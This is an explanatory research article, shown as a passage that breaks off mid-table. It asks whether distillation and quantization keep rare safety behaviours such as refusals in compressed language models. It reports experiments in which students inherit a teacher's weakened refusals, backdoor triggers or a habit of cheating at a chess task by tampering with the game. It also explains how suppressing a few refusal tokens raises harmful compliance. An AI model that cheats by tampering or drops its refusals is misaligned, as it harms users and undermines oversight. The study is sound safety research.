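# Does distribution-matching distillation preserve rare safety-relevant behaviors in compressed models?

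## Distillation, quantization and what makes a behavior rare

Model compression means making a copy of a trained neural network that needs less memory or computation to run. Large language models need a lot of memory, so a compressed copy can fit on devices where the original does not. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies, and are usually not the models that anyone evaluated. Developers compress models mainly in two ways. In distillation, they train one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In quantization, they keep the same model and store its numbers with fewer bits.

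After compressing a model, developers mostly check the copy's average score on standard benchmarks. Those averages barely reflect some behaviors that matter for safety, such as refusing to help build a weapon or admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviors survive compression. Some think a student that matches the teacher's full probability distribution inherits its rare behaviors along with the common ones. Others think a good average can hide the loss of rare behaviors. Still others think each quantized copy changes in its own way, so only testing a particular copy can show whether it kept them.

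The dispute concerns both whether a compressed model behaves like the original and whether it is safe, and these questions have different answers. A perfect copy of an unsafe model is also unsafe. A copy that refuses more requests than the original is a poor imitation, but it may be safer or merely less useful.

### Next-token probabilities and the distillation loss

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then picks a token, appends it and repeats. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

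Distillation in the strict sense uses those probabilities as the training target. At each position the training program compares the teacher's distribution, P, with the student's, Q, by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

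$$\text{Forward KL: } D(P\|Q)=\sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad \text{Reverse KL: } D(Q\|P)=\sum_c Q(c)\,\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

Forward KL averages the mismatch over what the teacher would say, reverse KL over what the student would say. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens and a harmful request. The teacher's reply can open with "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), "Sorry" or "Sure". Two students imitate it:

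| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Sorry" | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0999 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

For student A, the forward KL is 0.09 ln(0.09/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.053 − 0.016 = 0.037; the first token contributes nothing because the two probabilities are equal. The reverse KL is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.09) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) = −0.029 + 0.080 = 0.051. The two students are equally good imitations by forward KL, even though student A opens with "Sure" five times as often as the teacher and student B a hundred times less often. Reverse KL distinguishes them because it penalizes a student for putting probability where the teacher puts little.

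The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a teacher distribution with two peaks and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL, the student covers both peaks but also puts extra probability on the gap between them. Under reverse KL, it covers one peak and puts little probability on the other.

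A training run minimizes a single number, which is an average. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) defines the loss as the mean KL over the token positions in an answer, averaged over all answers in the transfer data, which is the prompts and text the student trains on. A position where the teacher refuses to explain nerve gas therefore counts as much as a position in a cooking recipe.

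### Written answers, and whose text the student trains on

Developers often use "distillation" to mean collecting a teacher's written answers and training the student to predict that text, without matching the teacher's probabilities. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, describes training this way on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and other models.

In the example above, one written answer gives the student one opening token, most likely "I", and no hint that "Sure" had a chance of 1 in 100. With enough sampled answers the difference would shrink. Song and Zheng show that the loss for predicting the teacher's tokens, averaged over the teacher's own probabilities, equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, a quantity that the student cannot change. So text sampled from the teacher pulls the student toward the same target, but noisily. Distinguishing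 a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.05 takes something like a hundred answers to the same or similar prompts. The full distribution supplies the figure at once. (In practice developers often keep only the teacher's few likeliest tokens, which gives up part of this advantage.)

A separate choice is which text to compare the teacher and student on. In off-policy distillation, the answers come from a human, the teacher or an older version of the student. In on-policy distillation, the current student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. On-policy distillation is used because a student trained only on text from other sources gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning that a small error rate ε on the expert's path can lead, in the worst case, to a total error of order εT² over T steps.

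On-policy training and reverse KL are often used together, but neither requires the other. Agarwal and colleagues built a method that sets the fraction of student-written text (from 0 to 1) and the divergence separately, and they found that the best divergence depended on the task. On-policy training changes the answers the student trains on but not the prompts, so if the prompts include no harmful requests, the student gets no direct practice at refusing them.

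### What quantization does

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, typically stored with 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. In the default format that Kaya tested, each group of 64 weights also stores numbers that scale and shift the sixteen values to fit that group, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The copy takes up roughly a quarter of the original's space.

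Ordinary post-training quantization does little more than round the model's numbers to a lower-precision format. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the one preparatory step, calibration, which uses a small sample of data to set the scale factors. In the simplest case, the largest value in the sample is mapped to the largest value the format can hold. There is no training or distillation loss, so nothing moves the compressed model's answers back toward the original's after rounding changes them.

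If rounding damages a model too much, developers can train the rounded model further. Quantization-aware training does this with the original kind of objective, such as predicting the next token of a reference text. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD), the method of Xin and colleagues, uses the full-precision original as teacher and minimizes the forward KL between it and the rounded copy. In their tests, QAD left the copy much closer to the original's probabilities than quantization-aware training did. Experiments on ordinary quantized copies show what rounding does to refusals, but because only QAD is distillation, they are only indirect evidence of whether matching a distribution preserves refusals.

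### Rare prompts and rare outputs

"Rare behavior" covers two situations that call for different remedies. A refusal is usually a near-certain response to a rare prompt. A well-trained chat model will almost always refuse to give bomb-making instructions, but such requests are rare. In the post-training data that *Llama-Nemotron* lists, safety examples make up 31,426 of 33.0 million, about one in a thousand. For a later Nvidia model, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists about 2,000 safety examples among some 11.5 million, fewer than one in five thousand, and those mix harmful prompts with benign ones. Xin and colleagues used data of this kind for distillation. For one Llama-Nemotron model, they sampled about 0.3 billion tokens from its own fine-tuning set, and an even sample would contain about one safety example in a thousand.

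Other behaviors are improbable on any single prompt, even a common one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behavior the query's elicitation probability. They found that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including queries that the model nearly always refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around refusals). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent when 10,000 answers were sampled per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

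Companies run these models on so many queries that even rare outputs can occur regularly. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance per query, a service with a million queries a day will produce it once a day on average, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one occurrence on any given day. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding such outputs, is motivated by the same concern that behaviors too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release.

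The distillation loss only weakly constrains behavior on rare prompts and the probability of rare outputs. If the teacher is very likely to refuse a harmful request, a student that complied would incur a large KL at the opening tokens, but such positions are too few to move the average much. With a rare output, the prompt may be common in the data, but the penalty on each prompt is tiny. If the teacher gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million and the student with probability one in ten thousand, that hundredfold increase can add as little as 0.00009 nats of forward KL over the whole answer. Adding harmful prompts to the transfer data would therefore help with rare prompts but do little about rare outputs.

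### The main test sets

Experiments on refusal mostly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, usually as judged by another model. A few public test sets recur:

- AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests, one of four safety tests that Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran on distilled models.
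- *HarmBench* (2024) contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them in text and 110 that combine text with images.
- *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 440 unsafe instructions, spread evenly over 44 topics so that no one kind of harm dominates the score.
- *XSTest* (2023) tests for the opposite fault, refusing too much, with 250 safe prompts that can look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.
- *TruthfulQA* (2021) asks 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out falsehoods that people commonly believe.

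These sets cover rare prompts reasonably well because they consist almost entirely of prompts that are scarce in ordinary data. However, collecting only one answer per prompt gives almost no information about rare outputs.

### Worse than what?

A claim that distillation made a model less safe needs a baseline, and studies use at least three: the teacher's behavior, the student's behavior before distillation, and an absolute standard of acceptable risk. Budathoki and colleagues distilled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 3 billion, using ordinary instructions in the model's usual chat format. The student complied with 12.2 percent of HarmBench requests before distillation and 39.8 percent afterwards, while the larger model, as released, complied with 8.7 percent. The distilled student was therefore 31 points worse than the larger model and 28 points worse than before distillation.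 Only the second difference measures the effect of distillation. If the standard were 5 percent, all three models would fail, and so would a perfect copy of the teacher. The teacher baseline also depends on which version of the larger model is used, because its compliance rate rose to 15.7 percent when Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned it in the same chat format.

In their Qwen models, the teacher was less safe than the student was before distillation. On SORRY-Bench, the teacher complied with 38.8 percent of requests and the student with 36.3 percent, so perfect imitation would have made the student slightly less safe. After distillation, the student complied with 41.0 percent, which was also more than the teacher.

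In QAD, the teacher is the full-precision original, and the "student before distillation" is the rounded copy, including any damage from rounding. Training can improve the rounded copy and still leave it worse than the original.

### Shift and churn

Once the baseline is settled, there are two ways to measure a change. Shift is the net change in the compliance rate, and churn is the share of prompts whose label (complied or not) changed in either direction. For example, out of ten harmful prompts, the original complies with prompts 1, 2 and 3, and a compressed copy complies with 3, 4 and 5. Both comply 30 percent of the time, so the shift is zero, but the label changed on prompts 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the churn is 40 percent. A second copy that complies with prompts 1 to 5 has a shift of +20 points and a churn of 20 percent. It is more faithful to the original than the first copy but more dangerous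 on these prompts.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, using ordinary benchmark questions. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They argued that developers should report accuracy alongside distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence or flips. A later, larger study, cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), compared flip rates with another measure of distance between distributions in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models.

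It is easy to read too much into churn in safety labels, though. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small chat models, a mild compression that barely changed their likelihood on reference text, and gave each model the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to continue. Between 3 and 10 percent of the labels changed, but the overall rates shifted by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Kaya's explanation is that many of these replies are close to the line between complying and refusing, so a tiny perturbation changes an early token and, as a result, the rest of the reply. Kaya therefore uses the 8-bit copy as a control and checks whether each 4-bit copy's rate moved by more than the 8-bit copy's did.

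## The case that matching the whole distribution carries rare behaviors along

Shift and churn both begin with a change in a model's output probabilities, so a student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly would show neither. Those probabilities determine how often a model refuses, which falsehoods it repeats and how often it gives a harmful answer, even if that is only once in a million tries. If the KL divergence between teacher and student is zero on every prompt, the student has all of the teacher's behaviors, including those nobody tested.

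In practice, a student model never reaches zero divergence from its teacher. Matching the whole distribution therefore preserves rare behaviors only if a small divergence means a small change in behavior, and if training on ordinary text also reduces the divergence on prompts that the text does not contain.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits how far the probability of any event A can differ between two distributions:

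$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D(P\|Q)}$$

The event can be "the next token is 'Sure'" or "the reply complies with the request". Nobody has to define the behavior in advance or collect examples of it, which is much of the appeal.

Xin and colleagues measured a KL of 0.004 nats per token for a QAD copy of a Llama-Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. The probability of any given next token can differ between the copy and the original by at most the square root of half the KL, which is about 4.5 percentage points at an average position.

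Refusal is a property of a whole reply, though, and divergence accumulates across tokens. The KL between two models' full replies equals the sum of the KLs at each position, averaged over the text the teacher would write. Over 300 tokens at 0.004 nats each, that comes to 1.2 nats, so the limit only guarantees that the student's refusal rate is within √0.6, or about 77 points, of the teacher's. Beyond 500 tokens, the limit passes 100 points and no longer constrains the student's refusal rate.

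The limit is tighter if the opening words decide whether the behavior occurs, as they often do with refusals. Over ten tokens, the divergence adds up to 0.04 nats, so the probability of the behavior can change by at most about 14 percentage points. This limit also assumes the worst case, where the student's entire divergence goes into one behavior. Most of it probably goes into harmless word choices, such as "large" instead of "big".

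Matching the full distribution barely constrains rare outputs, because even a huge relative increase in a tiny probability adds little KL divergence. If the teacher gives a harmful answer one time in a million and the student's distribution over full replies diverges from the teacher's by 0.004 nats, the student could still give that answer up to 0.4 percent of the time, or 4,000 times as often as the teacher.

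The figure of 0.004 is also an average, so it may not hold for rare prompts, and this is the critics' main objection to the view. The inequality therefore cannot show that students inherit rare behaviors. Better support comes from experiments in which distillation restored or transmitted behaviors that were missing from the distillation data.

### Nvidia's tests of quantization-aware distillation

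Xin and colleagues tested QAD on five Nvidia models. They rounded them to NVFP4, a 4-bit format that gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale. To compare QAD with ordinary quantization-aware training (QAT), they trained copies of the 49-billion-parameter model both ways and scored them on 5,000 held-out samples:

| | KL from the original (nats per token) | Cross-entropy on reference text |
|---|---|---|
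| Original | 0 | 0.408 |
| QAT copy | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| QAD copy | 0.004 | 0.416 |

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the reference text. By that measure, the QAT copy is as good as the original and the QAD copy is slightly worse. But the QAT copy's probabilities are nearly 80 times further from the original's than the QAD copy's are. QAT produced a different model that happened to predict this text equally well, and Xin and colleagues liken its effect to an extra stage of post-training. This is the best argument for judging a copy by its distribution, because a developer who looked only at cross-entropy would have seen no change from QAT.

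The difference also appears on reasoning tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Original | Rounded only | QAT | QAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 9B, AIME 2025 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
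| Nemotron Nano V2 9B, GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

On three of the four models, QAT did worse than rounding without training. Two of those three, Nemotron 3 Nano and AceReason, gained much of their skill in a late stage of reinforcement learning, while the reference text came wholly or partly from an earlier stage. Xin and colleagues conclude that QAT pulled the models back toward that text and undid what they had learned since. QAD used the same text but took its targets from the finished model, so it did not undo that learning. Developers often train refusals late too, so the same reasoning would apply to them.

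The recovery was incomplete on some tests. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the QAD copy of Nemotron 3 Nano scored 68.9 percent, the same as with rounding alone, while the original scored 72.1 percent. For each experiment, Xin and colleagues took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and reported the one with the best benchmark average, which slightly inflates the trained copies' scores.

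The experiment most relevant to rare behaviors left one kind of training data out of the distillation. AceReason's developers had trained it on both mathematics and code, but Xin and colleagues ran QAD on it with code alone. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 58.7 to 62.0 percent, as high as with both kinds of data and slightly higher than with mathematics alone (61.7). Distillation had repaired a skill that the transfer data did not exercise directly. Sequences of random tokens worked less well. They raised the AIME 2025 score to 60.0, but the scores on the previous year's AIME and on LiveCodeBench fell slightly below those of the rounded copy.

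The tests in the study and its appendices cover mathematics, coding, science questions, instruction following, long documents and image reading, but none measures refusal or honesty. Extending the result to refusals is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one. Rounding disturbs every weight, whatever its function, so the damage is general, and a repair made using code data might also fix refusals. On the other hand, mathematics and code both require step-by-step reasoning, so code data would have exercised much of what AceReason needs for mathematics, but declining a dangerous request has less in common with writing a program.

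### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025, suggests that the subject of the training data may matter less than one would think. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists came to name owls as its favorite animal, although the lists contained nothing about animals. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference passed when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

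Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point, and the core of the argument is short. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, starting from the weights that the student still has. For a given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then close to the starting point:

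$$\text{output gap}\approx J\Delta \qquad\quad \delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta \qquad\quad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

Here δ is the student's step and η is the learning rate. The last quantity is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, Δ, whatever the input. If Δ was a small step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step either increases the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged.

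The first relation fails when the two models have different starting points. The output gap then reflects every difference between them, and a direction in one model's weights has no particular meaning in the other's.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived a version of this argument for a small image classifier. They note that it idealizes the teacher's training as a single step. Over many steps the symmetry no longer holds, though in their analysis part of the pull toward the teacher remains.

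The argument also covers only the direction of the student's step, not its size. If JΔ is close to zero, the teacher's change barely affects its outputs on the chosen inputs, and the student learns very little. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured this in small ordinary networks, which they used as a comparison for quantum models. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained a copy further so that it confused trousers with sandals. A student with the same starting point learned to match that copy, but only on digits. The student picked up about 41 percent of the confusion with a very narrow network, less with wider ones, and almost none with convolutional networks. All of these students shared the teacher's starting point, so a shared starting point is not enough to transfer a behavior.

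The argument also applies to QAD, except that the student is the altered model instead of the teacher. The student is the teacher plus a rounding error, which training has to remove. While the error is small, every training step should move the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompts are about. That would explain why training on code repaired performance in mathematics. QAD is also an easier task than subliminal learning, because the student already has the behavior in slightly damaged form.

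One measurement counts against this picture. *Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of Nemotron 3 Nano with those of its 4-bit copies, on a similarity scale where 1 means a perfect match. The copy made by rounding alone scored 0.993 on average and 0.983 at the last layer. After QAD, the scores were 0.958 and 0.740, so distillation had moved the activations further from the original's even though it brought the test scores closer. When Tu and colleagues added a penalty for this drift, similarity returned to 0.994 and 0.985, and the LiveCodeBench score rose from 68.9 to 70.3 percent.

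So a QAD student starts close to its teacher but does not necessarily stay close. Two models that produce similar outputs through different internal computations can agree on the transfer data but differ on other prompts. It is still unknown whether the drift affects refusals, which Tu and colleagues did not test.

### How much passes through harmless data

In 2026 several groups measured how much of a safety-relevant trait a student picks up from data that does not show that trait. The students started as copies of the model the teacher was made from.

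In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher model's refusals by shifting its internal activations along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to about 1,000 benign prompts. With the strongest shift, their Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests and the student with 60. A control student that learned from the unaltered teacher complied with 6. By their measure, 61 percent of the teacher's loss of refusals passed to the student.

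Llama-2 behaved differently. The student complied with only 5 percent of requests when its teacher complied with 45 percent, and with 25 percent when the teacher reached 94 percent, a quarter of the teacher's loss in refusals. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's own safety training counteracted the signal up to a point. They did not run a control with a random shift of the same size, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any way.

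Those students learned from written answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared written answers with full probabilities. They fine-tuned teachers to give bad advice or bad critiques in one field, such as medicine, and then trained students on benign prompts. For the methods that used the teacher's answers, they first filtered out any that looked misaligned. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of coherent but misaligned replies was 6.7 percent in the original model and 83.3 percent in the teachers, on average. The students came out as follows:

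| How the student learned | Broad everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's written answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy, with the teacher scoring the student's own tokens | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| From the teacher's full probabilities (forward KL) | 71.5 | 31.8 |

Matching the teacher's full distribution on everyday prompts carried over about 85 percent of its misalignment, against 66 percent for copying its text. This is direct evidence that the distribution carries more of a teacher's character than its written answers do. But the prompts mattered more than the method. On mathematics problems, matching the full distribution with forward KL carried over only a third of the misalignment, even though the students saw six times as many examples per pass.

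In these experiments the student became less safe because it imitated its teacher closely. Imitating a safer teacher should therefore make a student safer, and Askin and colleagues tested this by training already misaligned students with an aligned teacher on data that wasn't specifically about safety. All three methods brought the students back nearly to the original model's level.

That result comes closest to showing that matching the whole distribution preserves rare behaviors. A damaged copy of a model recovered its good behavior from an undamaged version, without any safety data. The result has two weaknesses as evidence about compression. Askin and colleagues note that the models had gone through extensive safety training before the damage, which may make them easy to restore; a separate small student might have had no such training. Also, the recovered behavior was giving sound advice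 on everyday prompts, which is not rare. To learn whether a teacher chosen for its safety can protect refusals in particular, we have to look at training methods built around that idea.

Dubiński and colleagues found that more complicated traits can pass from teacher to student too. They steered a Qwen teacher into cheating at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. They trained students to match the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens on lists of numbers. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. The study also included a control that König and colleagues lacked: students of teachers steered in random directions, which cheated no more than the original model did.

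The training target made a large difference in one experiment, in which the teacher had learned to reproduce the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38 percent of the variance in the function's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. A student trained on the same text without the probabilities explained none.

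This kind of transfer can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or vanishes when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differs between training and testing. Deployed models run under many different system prompts.

### Behaviors tied to a rare trigger

The traits that transferred well were mostly broad ones. König and colleagues shifted their teacher's activations on every prompt, including benign ones, and a model that generally gives bad advice will word even harmless answers slightly differently. Such changes leave traces throughout the transfer data, but a behavior that appears only under a rare condition may leave none.

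Research on backdoors supports this. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* found that distilling a backdoored teacher on benign data largely fails to pass existing backdoors to the student, because their trigger words rarely occur in ordinary text.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to test whether a broad trait and a conditional one passed from teacher models to students. Some teachers had learned a benchmark's questions, and others had learned to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. The benchmark knowledge passed to students through every kind of training the researchers tried, including training on number lists, though the gains were only a few points. The triggered refusals did not pass through written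 text. Students refused 1.7 percent of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2 percent for the models they started from and nearly all for the teachers.

Matching the teacher's probabilities changed this considerably. Averaged over their experiments, students then refused about 20 percent of triggered prompts, and about 31 percent when the transfer data were ordinary questions and not numbers. Students of the teacher's own size inherited more than smaller ones:

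| Teacher | Student | Triggered prompts refused after matching probabilities on ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same model | 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 11 |
| Gemma-4B | Same model | 54 |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 31 |

Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between text and probabilities is large and consistent.

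Dubiński and colleagues found something similar with a harmless conditional habit. Their teacher answered in French 95.5 percent of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name. After matching the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 lists of numbers, students did so 23.5 percent of the time, and never when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. Students trained on the written lists alone needed 4.5 million of them and peaked at 17.0 percent. Dubiński and colleagues designed the experiment to favor transfer, for instance by keeping only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher.

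An ordinary refusal resembles these conditional behaviors. The harmful request is the trigger, and it seldom occurs in everyday transfer data. If so, a student that starts without the behavior should learn perhaps a fifth or a half of it by matching the teacher's probabilities, and next to nothing by copying its answers. The comparison is imperfect because harmful requests, unlike backdoor triggers, are not arbitrary strings. A model has to recognize danger to handle ordinary questions about medicines or fireworks, so benign data contains some of the knowledge behind a refusal, and refusals may transfer better than a backdoor would.

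QAD's task is easier than these experiments suggest because its student has the conditional behavior from the start. Training has to undo only the rounding error, which affects all prompts and therefore shows up in any data.

### When a shared starting point is a fair assumption

Transfer between different models is usually much weaker, at least through written data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5 student and a Llama-3.1 student trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen2.5 teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favorite in 57 to 80 percent of answers, depending on the settings, compared with a few percent for the Llama student. Dubiński and colleagues saw no transfer when a Nemotron student trained on answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student scored 9.5 percent on the counting task, compared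 with 9.3 percent for a control student.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait transfers as a direction in the model's activations, which the student learns because moving along it makes the teacher's text easier to predict. Moving along the direction improves prediction reliably when the direction and the text come from the same model, and less reliably when the text comes from another model. The account also covers failures within one model. For some animals, applying the direction by hand did not change the model's stated preference, and those preferences did not transfer through data either.

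Traits can transfer even between models with different starting points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small base models that differed in their initial weights, training data, size or architecture, and found that animal preferences passed between all of these pairings to some extent. This transfer was small when the students trained on number lists. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed, 19 percent did, with a median gain of under one point.

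On-policy distillation with full probabilities did better. It transferred a fondness for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in smaller controlled comparisons, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. This is encouraging for distilling into a separate student, but the preference seems to have passed through fairly obvious changes in word probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of animals from a version of the loss, almost nothing passed from their 160-million-parameter model to one of 410 million. The teacher had evidently raised the probability of words like "bear" across ordinary text, and the student copied that. The result may not extend to refusals, because there is no reason to expect a teacher that refuses dangerous requests to make "I can't help with that" more likely in the middle of a recipe.

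Evidence from unlearning, the removal of a skill from a trained model, also suggests that a student with its own initialization learns the behavior its teacher displays but not the skills that remain hidden in the teacher's weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) studied models that had been trained to suppress their skill in Korean or arithmetic. These models quickly regained the skill with a little further training, which implies that traces of it remained in their weights. A randomly initialized student distilled from one of them also lacked the skill, but took substantially longer to regain it.

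QAD meets the condition by construction, since the student starts as a rounded copy of its teacher. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes the same arrangement outside Nvidia. Xin and colleagues also tried distilling the rounded 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano V2 from a stronger 12-billion-parameter relative. It scored 69.8 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 71.5 percent when its own original was the teacher.

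Distillation into a separate, smaller model usually does not meet this condition. The two models have different numbers of weights and typically went through pretraining separately, so there is no common starting point from which to measure the teacher's change. A student made by deleting layers or neurons from the teacher is an intermediate case, since it keeps some of the original weights but loses the exact match the argument depends on. For a separate student, refusals are likely to carry over mainly to the extent that the transfer data contains requests that call for them, or that the student could already refuse before distillation.

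## The case that a good average hides lost behaviors

Even if the transfer data contains harmful requests, they may be so rare that a student can lose the right response to them with little change in the average KL. Training minimizes that average and developers report it, so the loss could go unnoticed. The same argument applies to any behavior confined to a small subset of prompts or token positions.

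### How little a lost refusal adds to the average

Suppose a slice makes up a share w of all token positions. The average KL is a weighted sum of the KL on the slice and the KL on the rest:

$$\bar D = w\,D_{\text{slice}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{rest}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\text{slice}}\le\frac{\bar D}{w}$$

KL is never negative, so one slice of the positions can contribute at most the whole average. If replies to harmful requests make up one position in a thousand and the average is 0.004 nats per token, as in Nvidia's QAD copy, the KL on those replies could be as high as 4 nats per token. Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much probabilities can change once KL reaches 2 nats, so the average guarantees nothing about those replies.

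An invented example shows how cheap a serious loss can be. The teacher refuses harmful requests with probability 0.98 and the student with probability 0.60, and a single token decides between refusing and complying. The forward KL at that token is

$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.60}+0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.40}=0.481-0.060\approx 0.42 \text{ nats}$$

The divergence at the deciding token, 0.42 nats, is about a hundred times the average of 0.004. But if one prompt in a thousand is harmful and replies run 300 tokens, only one position in 300,000 is a deciding token of this kind. The lost refusals then add 0.42/300,000, or about 0.0000014 nats, which is 0.035 percent of the average, even though the student's rate of complying with harmful requests has risen from 2 to 40 percent. If the student refused only 2 percent of these requests, that would still add just 0.3 percent to the average, which random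 variation between validation samples could easily hide.

The assumption that one token decides is a simplification, but it has some support. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) recounts the supporting finding that the KL divergence between models with and without safety training is large at those tokens and drops sharply afterwards.

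*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with its chat version and identified the 50 tokens that the chat version favored most when answering harmful requests, such as "I" and "cannot". Raising the scores of those tokens in the base model cut its compliance with harmful requests from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. Blocking them raised compliance to 41.5 percent, while the same changes to random tokens made little difference (35.0 and 34.0 percent). A few tokens strongly influence refusals, though blocking them did not remove all refusals. If the decision were spread over ten tokens with the same gap at each, the lost refusals would still add only 0.35 percent to the average.

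### Forward and reverse KL on rare outputs

A rare output adds little to the KL even when its prompt is common, but the direction of the KL determines which kind of error costs more. In this table, the probabilities are those of one type of reply to a given prompt, and the KL is for the choice between that type and everything else:

| Teacher | Student | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
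| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
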